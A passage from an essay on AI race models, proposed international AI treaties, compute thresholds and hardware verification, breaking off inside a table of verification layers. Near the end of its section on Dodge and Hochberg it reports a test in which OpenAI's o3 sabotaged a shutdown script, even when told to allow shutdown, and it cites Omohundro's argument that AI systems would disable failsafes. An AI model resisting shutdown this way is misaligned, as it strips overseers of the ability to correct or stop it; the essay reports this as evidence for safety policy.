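The minimum also means that, in this example, making capabilities public lowers the risk instead of raising it. The risk remains about 0.20 if each team knows only its own capability, but falls to about 0.04 if both capabilities are public. Because the follower can't go below 0.8, the leader can raise its own precautions above 0.8 by the full size of its lead and still win. A leader more than 0.2 ahead can therefore take complete precautions. This makes public capabilities much less worrying once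 each side can verify the other's safety.

These figures assume that inspectors can measure s itself, the probability that an AI will work without causing a disaster. In practice they would have to check what a laboratory does, such as how much compute it spends on safety research, and this may achieve much less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The racing laboratories spend half their compute on improving capabilities and 5 percent on safety research. They finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

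If every laboratory has to spend 25 percent on safety research, the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. A common rule on how much compute goes to capability research lengthens the period to 69 months and reduces the risk to 4.1 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these results are illustrations rather than forecasts. But they reveal a convenient assumption in the 2013 model, where precautions slow a team by definition, so a safety minimum also limits its speed. Gan's laboratories choose their speed separately, so they can meet a safety requirement and keep racing.

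Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed.

More radical openness does slow the race in Gan's model. If all the laboratories published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because teams in the 2013 model can see a rival's capability but can't copy it. Gan cautions that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that whatever they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

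### Luck, losers and unequal rivals

In the abstract of the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added that the results point towards safer development if they persist in more realistic models. Some of the results do persist, but the finding about public information depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state with a lead of d in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance. As m grows without limit, the model reduces to the 2013 model, in which the higher score always wins.

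They proved that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information. How public information compares depends on m. With enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, for example, public information is safer than private when m is below about 6. Races with public information are most dangerous when the two states are evenly matched, which is also when luck most reduces the reward for cutting corners.

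Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology gets closer to completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and they were putting more into speed and less into safety. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities will be most useful early and may become dangerous near the end of the race.

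The paper also gives examples of mistaken and accurate beliefs about a rival. In the late 1950s, American officials thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so they built their own quickly. They discovered their error in 1961, when the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public information might have prevented that race. But in 1957, Americans learned from the public launch of Sputnik that they were close behind in space, and this led them to speed up. These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety, since neither race carried a danger comparable to the disaster in the model.

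The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that if the loser's tests are dangerous too, both states take less care, because each receives a smaller share of the benefit from its own precautions. This second assumption describes AI development more closely, since several companies run powerful systems at once, and it suggests that the 2013 model underestimates the risks.

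The teams' enmity needn't be equal either. The public-information rule comes from the follower's decision about whether to compete, so the e in that formula is the follower's enmity. A leader with a margin of 0.3 takes precautions of 0.3 if the follower's enmity is 1 and 0.6 if it is 0.5, whatever the leader's own enmity. Reassuring the state in second place therefore does more for safety than reassuring the leader. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the public-information case to firms that agree in advance to share their profits, which would reassure the firm in second place.

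States may also differ in how much they fear a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that autocracies might fear it less than democracies, and found that a cautious state becomes less careful when it races against a less cautious one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models how states decide when to deploy a risky technology, has a more encouraging result: in moderate rivalries, the follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

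### The price of safety and the number of teams

In the 2013 model, precautions only slow a team down. In practice, some make a product more reliable, and a company that causes an accident may lose its customers. To see how much this matters, suppose that precautions slow a team only half as much, so that its score is c − s/2. With two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and no information, the equilibrium safety level rises from 1/2 to 1 and the risk falls to zero. Safety techniques that slow teams down less could therefore reduce risk as much as a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggested directing research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks.

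Unlike in the no-information case, adding teams can make the race safer when teams have private information and µ is high, because the winner is less likely to be weak enough to gamble. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that merging teams was usually helpful and that dividing them would make sense only in very specific situations.

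Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, support that view with a model in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms increases both speed and the risk of disaster. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms continue to race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

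The same cutoff determines whether extra resources are dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to devote to precautions. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a race between two or three developers, although this depends on firms choosing to use the extra resources for safety.

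Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that a firm can lead its rivals to slow down by credibly committing to go slower itself. In Gan's model, however, when one laboratory adopts the coordinated pace on its own, the others slow only partway to that pace, and the risk falls by much less than it would under a rule for all of them.

### Whether a shared disaster deters anyone

In the 2013 model, the prospect of disaster restrains the teams, but too weakly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to act first in which the prospect of catastrophe, however severe, doesn't make anyone wait. The catastrophe harms every player, so each player counts the same harm against acting and against waiting, and it cancels out.

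The cancellation holds only if a player's decision to wait does not affect the risk of catastrophe. That may be roughly true for a small contender who expects others to go ahead regardless, but it is less convincing for a leading state, whose own choices change the risk. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model respond to the risk because each controls how safe its AI will be if it wins.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could favour a moratorium. Two countries choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which has a safety level of 0.85 in the paper's main case. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so W represents enmity. If two evenly matched countries both pause, each has an expected payoff of 1 − W/2. A country that raced and was certain to win would expect 0.85, so when W is below 0.3 it would do better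 if both paused.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how bad it would be to come second. Governments that expect superintelligence to give the winner near-total dominance would put W close to 1, which would make the case for a voluntary pause much weaker.

### Races with more than one move

The teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to what they learn. This seriously limits what the model can show about treaties, because reciprocity requires at least two moves. Later models let the competitors react to each other. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an early example, developers complete a series of steps. Those who ignore safety procedures move faster and avoid the cost, but risk a personal setback.

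Researchers have also turned this kind of race into a game for volunteers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version from Domingos and Han in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Unsafe development always earns more in that round, but every unsafe choice increases the chance that the company loses everything at the end.

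*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on their position and on what their opponents had done. Unsafe development gave players who were behind a chance to catch up, and players still chose it when the personal risk was high. This fits the private-information case, in which weak teams also gamble. But the players had little to lose compared with a government or a company, and the danger fell only on the player who chose unsafe development.

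When competitors can react to each other, each can also use information about its rival to make its own restraint depend on the rival's. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that develop at full speed until they stop for good. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing, and it ends the profits of both. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will develop past a certain limit. A firm that stops at that limit knows its rival will see this and stop too.

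Slow detection can prevent this cooperation. In one numerical example, if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, because a firm that stopped would wait too long for its rival to follow. If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

When trust is poor, a partial improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and that an irrational rival would never stop. With the same numbers, rational firms can still agree to stop together if news of each other's actions takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it arrives somewhat faster, each firm is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. Cooperation becomes possible again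 when the delay falls below about 0.56, because the risk of stopping first is then small enough to accept.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it. The firms can either race or pace themselves to stay within the safe limit. In one of the paper's examples, safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, pacing can't last when that rate is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

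Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Firms often use models internally before releasing them, so a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival has reason to respond. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company, such as METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release. Such information about capability can make a one-move race more dangerous, but it can sustain an agreement in a race with repeated moves. A firm that speeds up knows that its rival will soon find out and do the same.

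## What a treaty would restrict and who would decide

The race models represent speed and safety as numbers, so a limit on either is easy to write. Treaty drafters have to describe what they want to forbid, or find a measurable proxy for it, and then choose who applies the rule. The early drafters mostly left the definition to experts. A more recent draft uses the amount of computation that goes into training a model as its measure.

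### Wilson's treaty

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought Grant Wilson's proposal was possibly the most detailed one for regulating AGI up to that time. His *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposed a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, because he expected the three to overlap and wanted states to be able to add new dangers without negotiating from scratch. The treaty also had to be global, because researchers could move to avoid restrictions. For example, Richard Seed, an American physicist who hoped to be the first person to clone a human, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States outlawed it.

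Wilson built the treaty on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments can or must act against a serious danger before they are certain of it. He rejected the weaker versions. Under the UN climate convention, countries should not use scientific uncertainty to justify delay, but they are not obliged to act. World trade rules let a country take extra precautions if it chooses, which would leave some countries much less careful than others. Wilson preferred the approach of the convention on trade in endangered species, whose members must act in a species' best interest when the evidence is uncertain.

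Once a body of experts found "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level, every state would have to regulate the technology, or prohibit it until scientists understood the risk better. (Sotala and Yampolskiy quote the phrase as "reasonable level of concern".) The burden of proof could also shift to developers, who would have to rebut the experts' concern before continuing.

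For some risks, nobody can estimate a probability even after extensive research. Under Wilson's proposal, experts could then work out how to prevent the worst case, and states would have to take those steps if the cost was modest. Wilson gave the example of requiring an approved failsafe in every superintelligent AI that controls weapons. That is a modest measure only if the failsafe works on a system with reasons to disable it, and Omohundro had already argued that AI systems with a wide range of goals would defend themselves.

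The experts would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society from different parts of the world. They would have powers like those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. They could require permits, ban technologies, set laboratory rules and make violators liable even if no harm resulted. States could overrule them by a majority or two-thirds vote, and a similar vote could change the treaty for every member. Wilson took this from the Montreal Protocol, whose members can tighten the limits on ozone-depleting substances by a two-thirds vote.

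The treaty would also impose duties on the people doing the research:

- Scientists would train in the risks of their field and follow a code of conduct. Professional bodies like lawyers' bar associations would enforce it, and members would have to report colleagues who broke it.
- Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register internationally, give notice of certain activities, open their records to inspectors and protect themselves against theft. Each state would keep the number of laboratories low enough to oversee.
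- Researchers would remove sensitive details from publications, but could still publish the rest.

Wilson added safeguards for the public, including a comment period before any major decision that wasn't urgent. He also proposed new courts, either national "science courts" that would have to consider minority scientific opinions or an international court open to ordinary citizens. His reason was that American judges consider whether expert evidence is testable and generally accepted, but nobody can test a global catastrophe, and few scientists will agree that a very unlikely one is coming. He had studied the failed attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, where CERN's own scientists had assessed the risk.

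The voting rules are a serious weakness for AI. If every state has one vote, the United States and China could both oppose a ban and be outvoted, so neither has much reason to join. Wilson thought bioengineering was the only one of the three technologies that posed an immediate danger, and many of his measures suit it better than AI. For example, he endorsed a proposal to program DNA synthesisers to refuse dangerous sequences. Experts can at least begin to list such sequences, but nobody had a comparable list of dangerous programs.

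Wilson considered placing the treaty under the United Nations or the World Health Organization, although the WHO had produced only one convention, on tobacco. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) thought a new body might be best. The UN Environment Programme already worked on several of these technologies, but AI seemed to fall outside its mandate.

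### Review boards and the proposals of 2018

In 2004, the American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board that would review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed boards modeled on those that oversee medical and social research at universities. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the plan, a board that found a project to be AGI research could supervise it, limit its funding, or ban some or all of it, while safety research would be encouraged.

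Unlike Wilson's experts, who would judge whole technologies, such boards would judge individual projects. This is an advantage in a field as varied as AI, because a board can reject one risky design without rejecting everything similar. But a board can review only what researchers submit, and a national board has no power abroad. Wilson had noted a related gap in American biology, where an advisory board made training recommendations for federally funded institutions while a growing number of private institutions did experimental work. The gap is wider in AI, where companies do most of the leading research.

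In *Beyond MAD?*, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed that every UN member ratify a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" building on the 23 principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. They hoped states would then develop a single AGI together. For a world not ready to cooperate that closely, they proposed a watchdog that would track government and corporate projects in every country and could freeze or terminate unlawful ones on its own authority. They admitted that states were less likely to accept the watchdog than the joint project, since it is perhaps easier to bring people together to do something than to create a group that tells everyone else not to do it.

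They didn't explain how the watchdog would recognise an unlawful project. The Asilomar principles are broad aims, such as safety and shared benefit, which an inspector could not use to decide whether a particular program was an attempt at AGI.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, paid more attention to what states would accept. They describe hard law as binding, precise (or open to clarification later) and subject to a third party that interprets and enforces it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it requires states to give up more sovereignty, takes longer to negotiate and is harder to change. Because AI was new, fast-moving and relevant to national security, they thought a binding agreement was not yet feasible.

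In "Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution" (2018), Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would start as an informal forum and issue non-binding guidelines and standards. They wanted it to begin before countries adopted conflicting policies that would be politically hard to undo. They thought strong oversight and enforcement would probably become indispensable later. One of their precedents was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gradually turned into the World Trade Organization.

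This is the most politically realistic of the early designs, but the precedent is discouraging for anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, because 48 years passed between the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947 and the World Trade Organization in 1995. As an alternative, Worley proposed that AGI developers set up an organisation to regulate themselves, which might not have to wait for governments. Its members would still have to agree on what counted as AGI development.

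### Where ordinary AI ends

Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt had raised this problem six years earlier, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They had an interest in the answer because they were developing OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, but their objection doesn't depend on that interest. They accepted that ordinary AI and AGI were different in concept, but doubted that anyone could write a rigorous test to separate ordinary AI from "proto-AGI", a system that represents dramatic partial progress towards human-level AI. They asked how intelligent a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a government banned it. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts, which met largely to devise such tests, had reached no definitive conclusion.

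They also thought there would never be a good time for a ban. Before a breakthrough convinced the public that human-level AI was near, a ban would threaten useful products such as search engines and trading systems. After the breakthrough, which they called an "AGI Sputnik" moment, governments would find AGI too valuable to give up, and development would move faster than the negotiations. A ban that some countries secretly broke might be worse than none, because it could leave the first AGI to developers who cared less about ethics.

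Vaynman and Volpe's account of dual-use technology helps explain why an unclear boundary also obstructs agreements between states. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian life and the armed forces. Anyone can tell a battleship from a freighter, so a naval treaty needs little intrusive inspection. A centrifuge plant is harder to judge because it can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But few sites have centrifuges, and inspectors can examine a site closely without learning much about the rest of the economy.

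AI falls into their "dead zone" because its uses are hard to tell apart and hard to inspect without exposing other sensitive activities. To find out whether a model is for customer service or cyberattacks, inspectors might have to examine the model, its training data and users' requests, in a data centre that may also serve banks, hospitals and an army. But if a state limits inspectors' access, its rivals have little reason to trust it.

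Goertzel and Pitt's objection is convincing against any rule that requires officials to judge how general or intelligent a program is, but is weaker against a rule that covers only the largest projects, regardless of what the resulting system is for.

### Compute thresholds and lists of forbidden research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, published a draft agreement of this kind in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence, and its main working rules are thresholds on the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used to train a model.

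The draft would also let groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or equivalent hardware, stay outside monitored facilities. A group of 16 cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The last column below shows how long it would take to reach each threshold, assuming a plausible round figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip.

| Operations used | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² in training | Report, approval and monitoring | 18 days |
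| Above 10²³ in post-training | Prohibited | 6 months |
| Above 10²⁴ in any training | Prohibited | 5 years |

Post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model, has a lower limit than training as a whole. This makes sense because a developer can start from a powerful existing model.

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, beginning with GPT-4. Each used more than ten times the computation the agreement would allow, so companies could not legally repeat the training of models they already sell. The draft allows exceptions for some specialised training, such as for medical purposes.

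A compute threshold largely avoids the question the workshop couldn't answer. Inspectors don't have to decide whether a model is a proto-AGI if they can establish how many chips ran and for how long. The next section explains how they might do this. States would also delegate less authority than under Wilson's treaty. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously. A technical body could update the definitions, but either country could veto the changes. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change important thresholds for up to thirty days without the council's approval. Any training run above the lowest threshold would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

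The threshold's main weakness is that it limits computation, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10²⁵ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over two years. To keep the limit equally strict, the technical body would have to lower it at the same rate, to 10²² in a little over four years. A group of 16 chips, too small for the agreement to cover, could then exceed the limit in 18 days. If AI systems began to improve the algorithms themselves, this could happen much sooner.

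A developer can also stay under the limit by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which may take much less computation than achieving the same ability independently. A limit on new training does not remove the powerful models that people have already downloaded.

MIRI's draft would also restrict research, to address better algorithms. It covers research on more efficient AI chips, ways to spread training across many locations, and methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems or greatly reduce the computation they need. The technical body would review some of this research, and states would prohibit the rest. One precedent is the "born secret" doctrine of the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it.

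This brings back much of the problem that the threshold avoided. Officials would have to judge whether a new method moved AI significantly "toward superintelligent performance", which is close to the judgement Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could make rigorously. Companies also want cheaper training and better chips for commercial reasons, so the list would cover a great deal of civilian research. Still, this is a narrower task than policing all of AI, and the threshold gives officials time to do it. As Sotala and Yampolskiy warned, rules may also fail if researchers follow only the letter of them and privately think the danger is exaggerated.

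### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They wrote for the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the middle section, which contains much of the argument about verification.

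They expect China to cheat. They think American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They also think China wants a treaty because it is behind and would gain if it could slow everyone else down while speeding itself up.

They consider it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief or draft a phishing campaign, and an inventory would not show the difference. Competition depends on computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which they consider suitable for inspections or ceilings. They cite, among other examples, the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany broke without consequences, and the 1953 "Atoms for Peace" programme, which spread technology and training that sometimes ended up in nuclear weapons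 programmes.

Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise while developing AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control of these inputs could last five to ten years.

The best reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that their own alternative also depends on tracking chips. To keep advanced chips out of China, the United States would have to know where they were and who was using them. They acknowledge that this includes chips already in circulation and chips rented through the cloud. MIRI's draft depends on much the same supply chain. If officials can track chips well enough to deny them to a rival that is trying to hide them, it is hard to see why they could not track them at all under a treaty that also gave them declared sites and inspectors inside China.

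The evidence of leaks affects both export controls and a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg mention alleged chip smuggling through Singapore and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. But a treaty needs more precision, because it could fail if one project stayed hidden, while export controls can succeed by slowing China down. Dodge and Hochberg therefore make a good case that an agreement would need much better tracking than exists today, but not that verification is impossible.

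The claim that China would benefit because it is behind also depends on cheating. If both countries kept to the same limit, the United States would not lose its lead in computing power or chipmaking. The example of Versailles is limited too, because the other powers knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond, which better inspections would not have changed.

Winning the race would not remove the danger of an accident. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They infer that controlling the spread of such systems is very important. But export controls would not make the American systems safer, and developing them as fast as possible would leave less time to fix them.

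### Commitments in 2026

Governments have agreed to far less than any of these drafts would require. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they accepted no limits on developing it. The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but excludes national defence. Later that year, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, finds that existing regulatory initiatives cover matters such as consumer safety, cybersecurity and privacy but not the possible threat to human existence.

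Negotiations have continued on narrower subjects. According to The Science Diplomat, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, but left open whether the rules would be binding. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to set the rules in its own favour.

In the United States, some legislators want to begin with a national ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with any of several listed "precursor" traits. It has not become law. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar also wanted the next Congress to consider a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This ban would directly target the process Good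 described in 1965, but it would also need a clear boundary. Engineers already use AI systems to write code for the next ones, so legislators would have to decide how much of the work humans must still do.

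## Monitoring computers, chip factories and researchers

Under any agreement, each party needs a way to check whether the others are complying. The early writers were mostly pessimistic about this, including Shulman and Armstrong, who expected it to require extremely intrusive monitoring. But a few people noticed that computers depend on a small number of very expensive factories, and detailed verification schemes later built on this observation.

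### McGinnis's objection

The fullest early objection came from a law professor at Northwestern University. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that nobody could verify a treaty giving up AI, or even one limited to AI weapons. He was replying to Joy's call for relinquishment, and he wanted the American government to fund research on AI that would not harm humans instead. His argument has six steps:

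1. No country is likely to give up AI alone, and if the United States did so, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. Any restraint would therefore have to be global.
2. International institutions can't verify even a ban on making nuclear weapons, and Iran and North Korea show how hard it is to persuade a determined state to give them up.
3. Only a few technologies go into a nuclear bomb, but many routes lead to strong AI (machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought), and researchers will probably discover more.
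4. A bomb requires substantial infrastructure, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage".
5. Few groups other than states can afford to build a bomb, but institutions no richer than colleges do AI research, and it might be possible with even less.
6. Researchers won't restrain themselves. Many would refuse to take Joy's oath because they don't share his fears. Governments would stop others from keeping it, and private industry would pay them well to break it. Even a willing scientist could not predict which discoveries would eventually advance AI.

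McGinnis concluded that verification was a "nonstarter". He thought a government would have trouble enforcing a ban even on its own residents.

If there are many routes to AI, inspectors don't know what to look for, and if the work fits in a garage, they can't find it. These are strong arguments against inspecting research, but much weaker ones against inspecting the machines on which the research runs. McGinnis listed powerful hardware as one of three conditions for strong AI, and he expected computers to match the capacity of the human brain between 2025 and 2030. But he didn't consider whether a treaty could restrict that hardware. He also limited his conclusion to the technology of the time.

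### The first proposals to restrict or watch hardware

Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, an essay he revised until 2012, agreed that restricting software was hopeless but proposed a moratorium on faster chips. He thought a few clever insights might be enough to produce AI, because the human genome would fit on an audio CD and only a tiny part of it separates humans from chimpanzees. A small team of programmers anywhere could have those insights. But nobody can make advanced processors in a garage, because this takes ultra-pure silicon, extremely precise machinery and large teams of specialists.

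His precedent was the control of nuclear fuel. Building a simple bomb is relatively easy for anyone who has enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but making these materials is much harder, so governments control them.

Berglas saw a serious problem with his own plan, because existing computers might already be powerful enough. He estimated that speech recognition, which an ordinary desktop computer could do almost as well as a person, takes up at least 0.01 percent of the human brain. A machine ten thousand times as fast as a desktop might then match the whole brain, and engineers could soon build one. So he wanted governments to destroy existing processors as well and return to machines about as powerful as those of 1990, which he thought would still run nearly all useful software except games with elaborate graphics. Few governments would accept such a sacrifice, and Berglas later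 told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought hardware could be restricted effectively.

Gwern examined the factories in more detail in *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay first written in 2012 and often updated. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This improvement depends on chip factories, or fabs. The cost of a fab had risen from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010, and one company was planning a $26 billion fab, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in modern money. As costs rose, companies dropped out. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with features 130 nanometres wide, but only five could make them at 20 to 22 nanometres.

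Fabs are also fragile. In December 2010 a power interruption of about 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba memory factory cut world production of flash memory by 7.5 percent for the quarter. Fabs are hard to hide because a modern one may have clean rooms a quarter of a mile on each side and use 55 to 65 megawatts of electricity. Illegal drug laboratories, by contrast, succeed because they are small and use old, simple methods. Gwern concluded that states could slow Moore's law by regulating fabs.

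Nuclear proliferation seemed to support this. Experts had once expected nuclear weapons to spread to many countries, but few acquired them, and most newcomers built fairly crude bombs. Gwern inferred that governments can control the most advanced version of a technology much more easily than older versions. North Korea could make a few small bombs, but it would soon go bankrupt if it tried to double its arsenal every eighteen months, as the chip industry does with transistors.

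The essay was mainly about whole brain emulation, which Gwern expected to need enormous computing power. AI based on better algorithms might need much less, so slower chips would make that kind of AI more likely to arrive first. This would not do much to reassure people who fear both. Gwern also thought China was unlikely to join, because its government depended on economic growth and saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against it.

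Berglas and Gwern wanted to limit what factories produced, while Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI, suggested monitoring developers. In *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015), he called on all governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence. Governments would search the world for groups training such a system or already getting significant help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but wouldn't have to explain how the systems worked. Past a certain point, governments could require developers to keep their computers off the internet and have a person approve each step of self-improvement.

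Altman accepted that a "lone wolf in a garage" might succeed, but thought a talented group with a lot of resources was more likely to. Such groups need investors, and most investors don't want to break major laws. This was a better forecast than McGinnis's, although Altman did not propose tracking hardware and said little about how a government would find a group that was hiding.

In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping development altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail, because building superintelligence becomes cheaper each year and more groups are trying. They were running OpenAI when they wrote this, so they had an obvious interest in the question, but falling costs are a problem for any verification scheme.

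In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) identified hardware as a practical point of control for the AI that companies were already building. He argued that chip production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. He had in mind export controls, industrial policy and technical standards more than arms control. Hwang also warned that this opportunity might not last, because researchers were working on methods that learn from fewer examples or carry knowledge from one task to another, which could reduce the need for computing power. Restricting chips would give developers even more reason to find such methods.

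### How AI development moved into data centres

McGinnis's description of AI research was close to accurate when he wrote it. Only a minority of researchers then worked on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Hwang recounts that no team in a leading image-recognition contest got its error rate below 25 percent in 2010 or 2011. In 2012 three researchers did so with a neural network called AlexNet. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, which they could have done in a garage.

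Graphics chips suited neural networks because they do many calculations at once, and AlexNet's success encouraged others to use more of them. Hwang points out that computing power can also replace other resources. A developer with enough chips needs less real-world data, because a system can practise in a simulation or play against copies of itself.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest projects were using close to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips by early 2025. An Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Few colleges and no garage projects could compete on that scale. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

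Advanced chips had become something like the nuclear fuel in Berglas's comparison, because they were expensive, necessary and hard to make. But highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while companies buy AI chips by the million for ordinary business. Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips are used for as well as who has them.

### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues, writing for RAND, consider rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Mauricio Baker had earlier written the study of nuclear verification, and the new scheme likewise relies on declarations that inspectors then check. To trust a rival, a government would need to know that:

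- the rival really used its declared chips as it reported;
- those uses followed the rules;
- the declared chips did no other large-scale work;
- the rival had no large collection of undeclared chips.

A scheme is only about as good as the weakest of these checks, because a careful cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false reports but find only 20 percent of hidden sites, the cheat will build a hidden site and have an 80 percent chance of going undetected.

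Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle each could cover all four points by itself, so several together would provide backup.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | State of readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Common, but probably not secure against a determined state | Insecure chips may need replacing |
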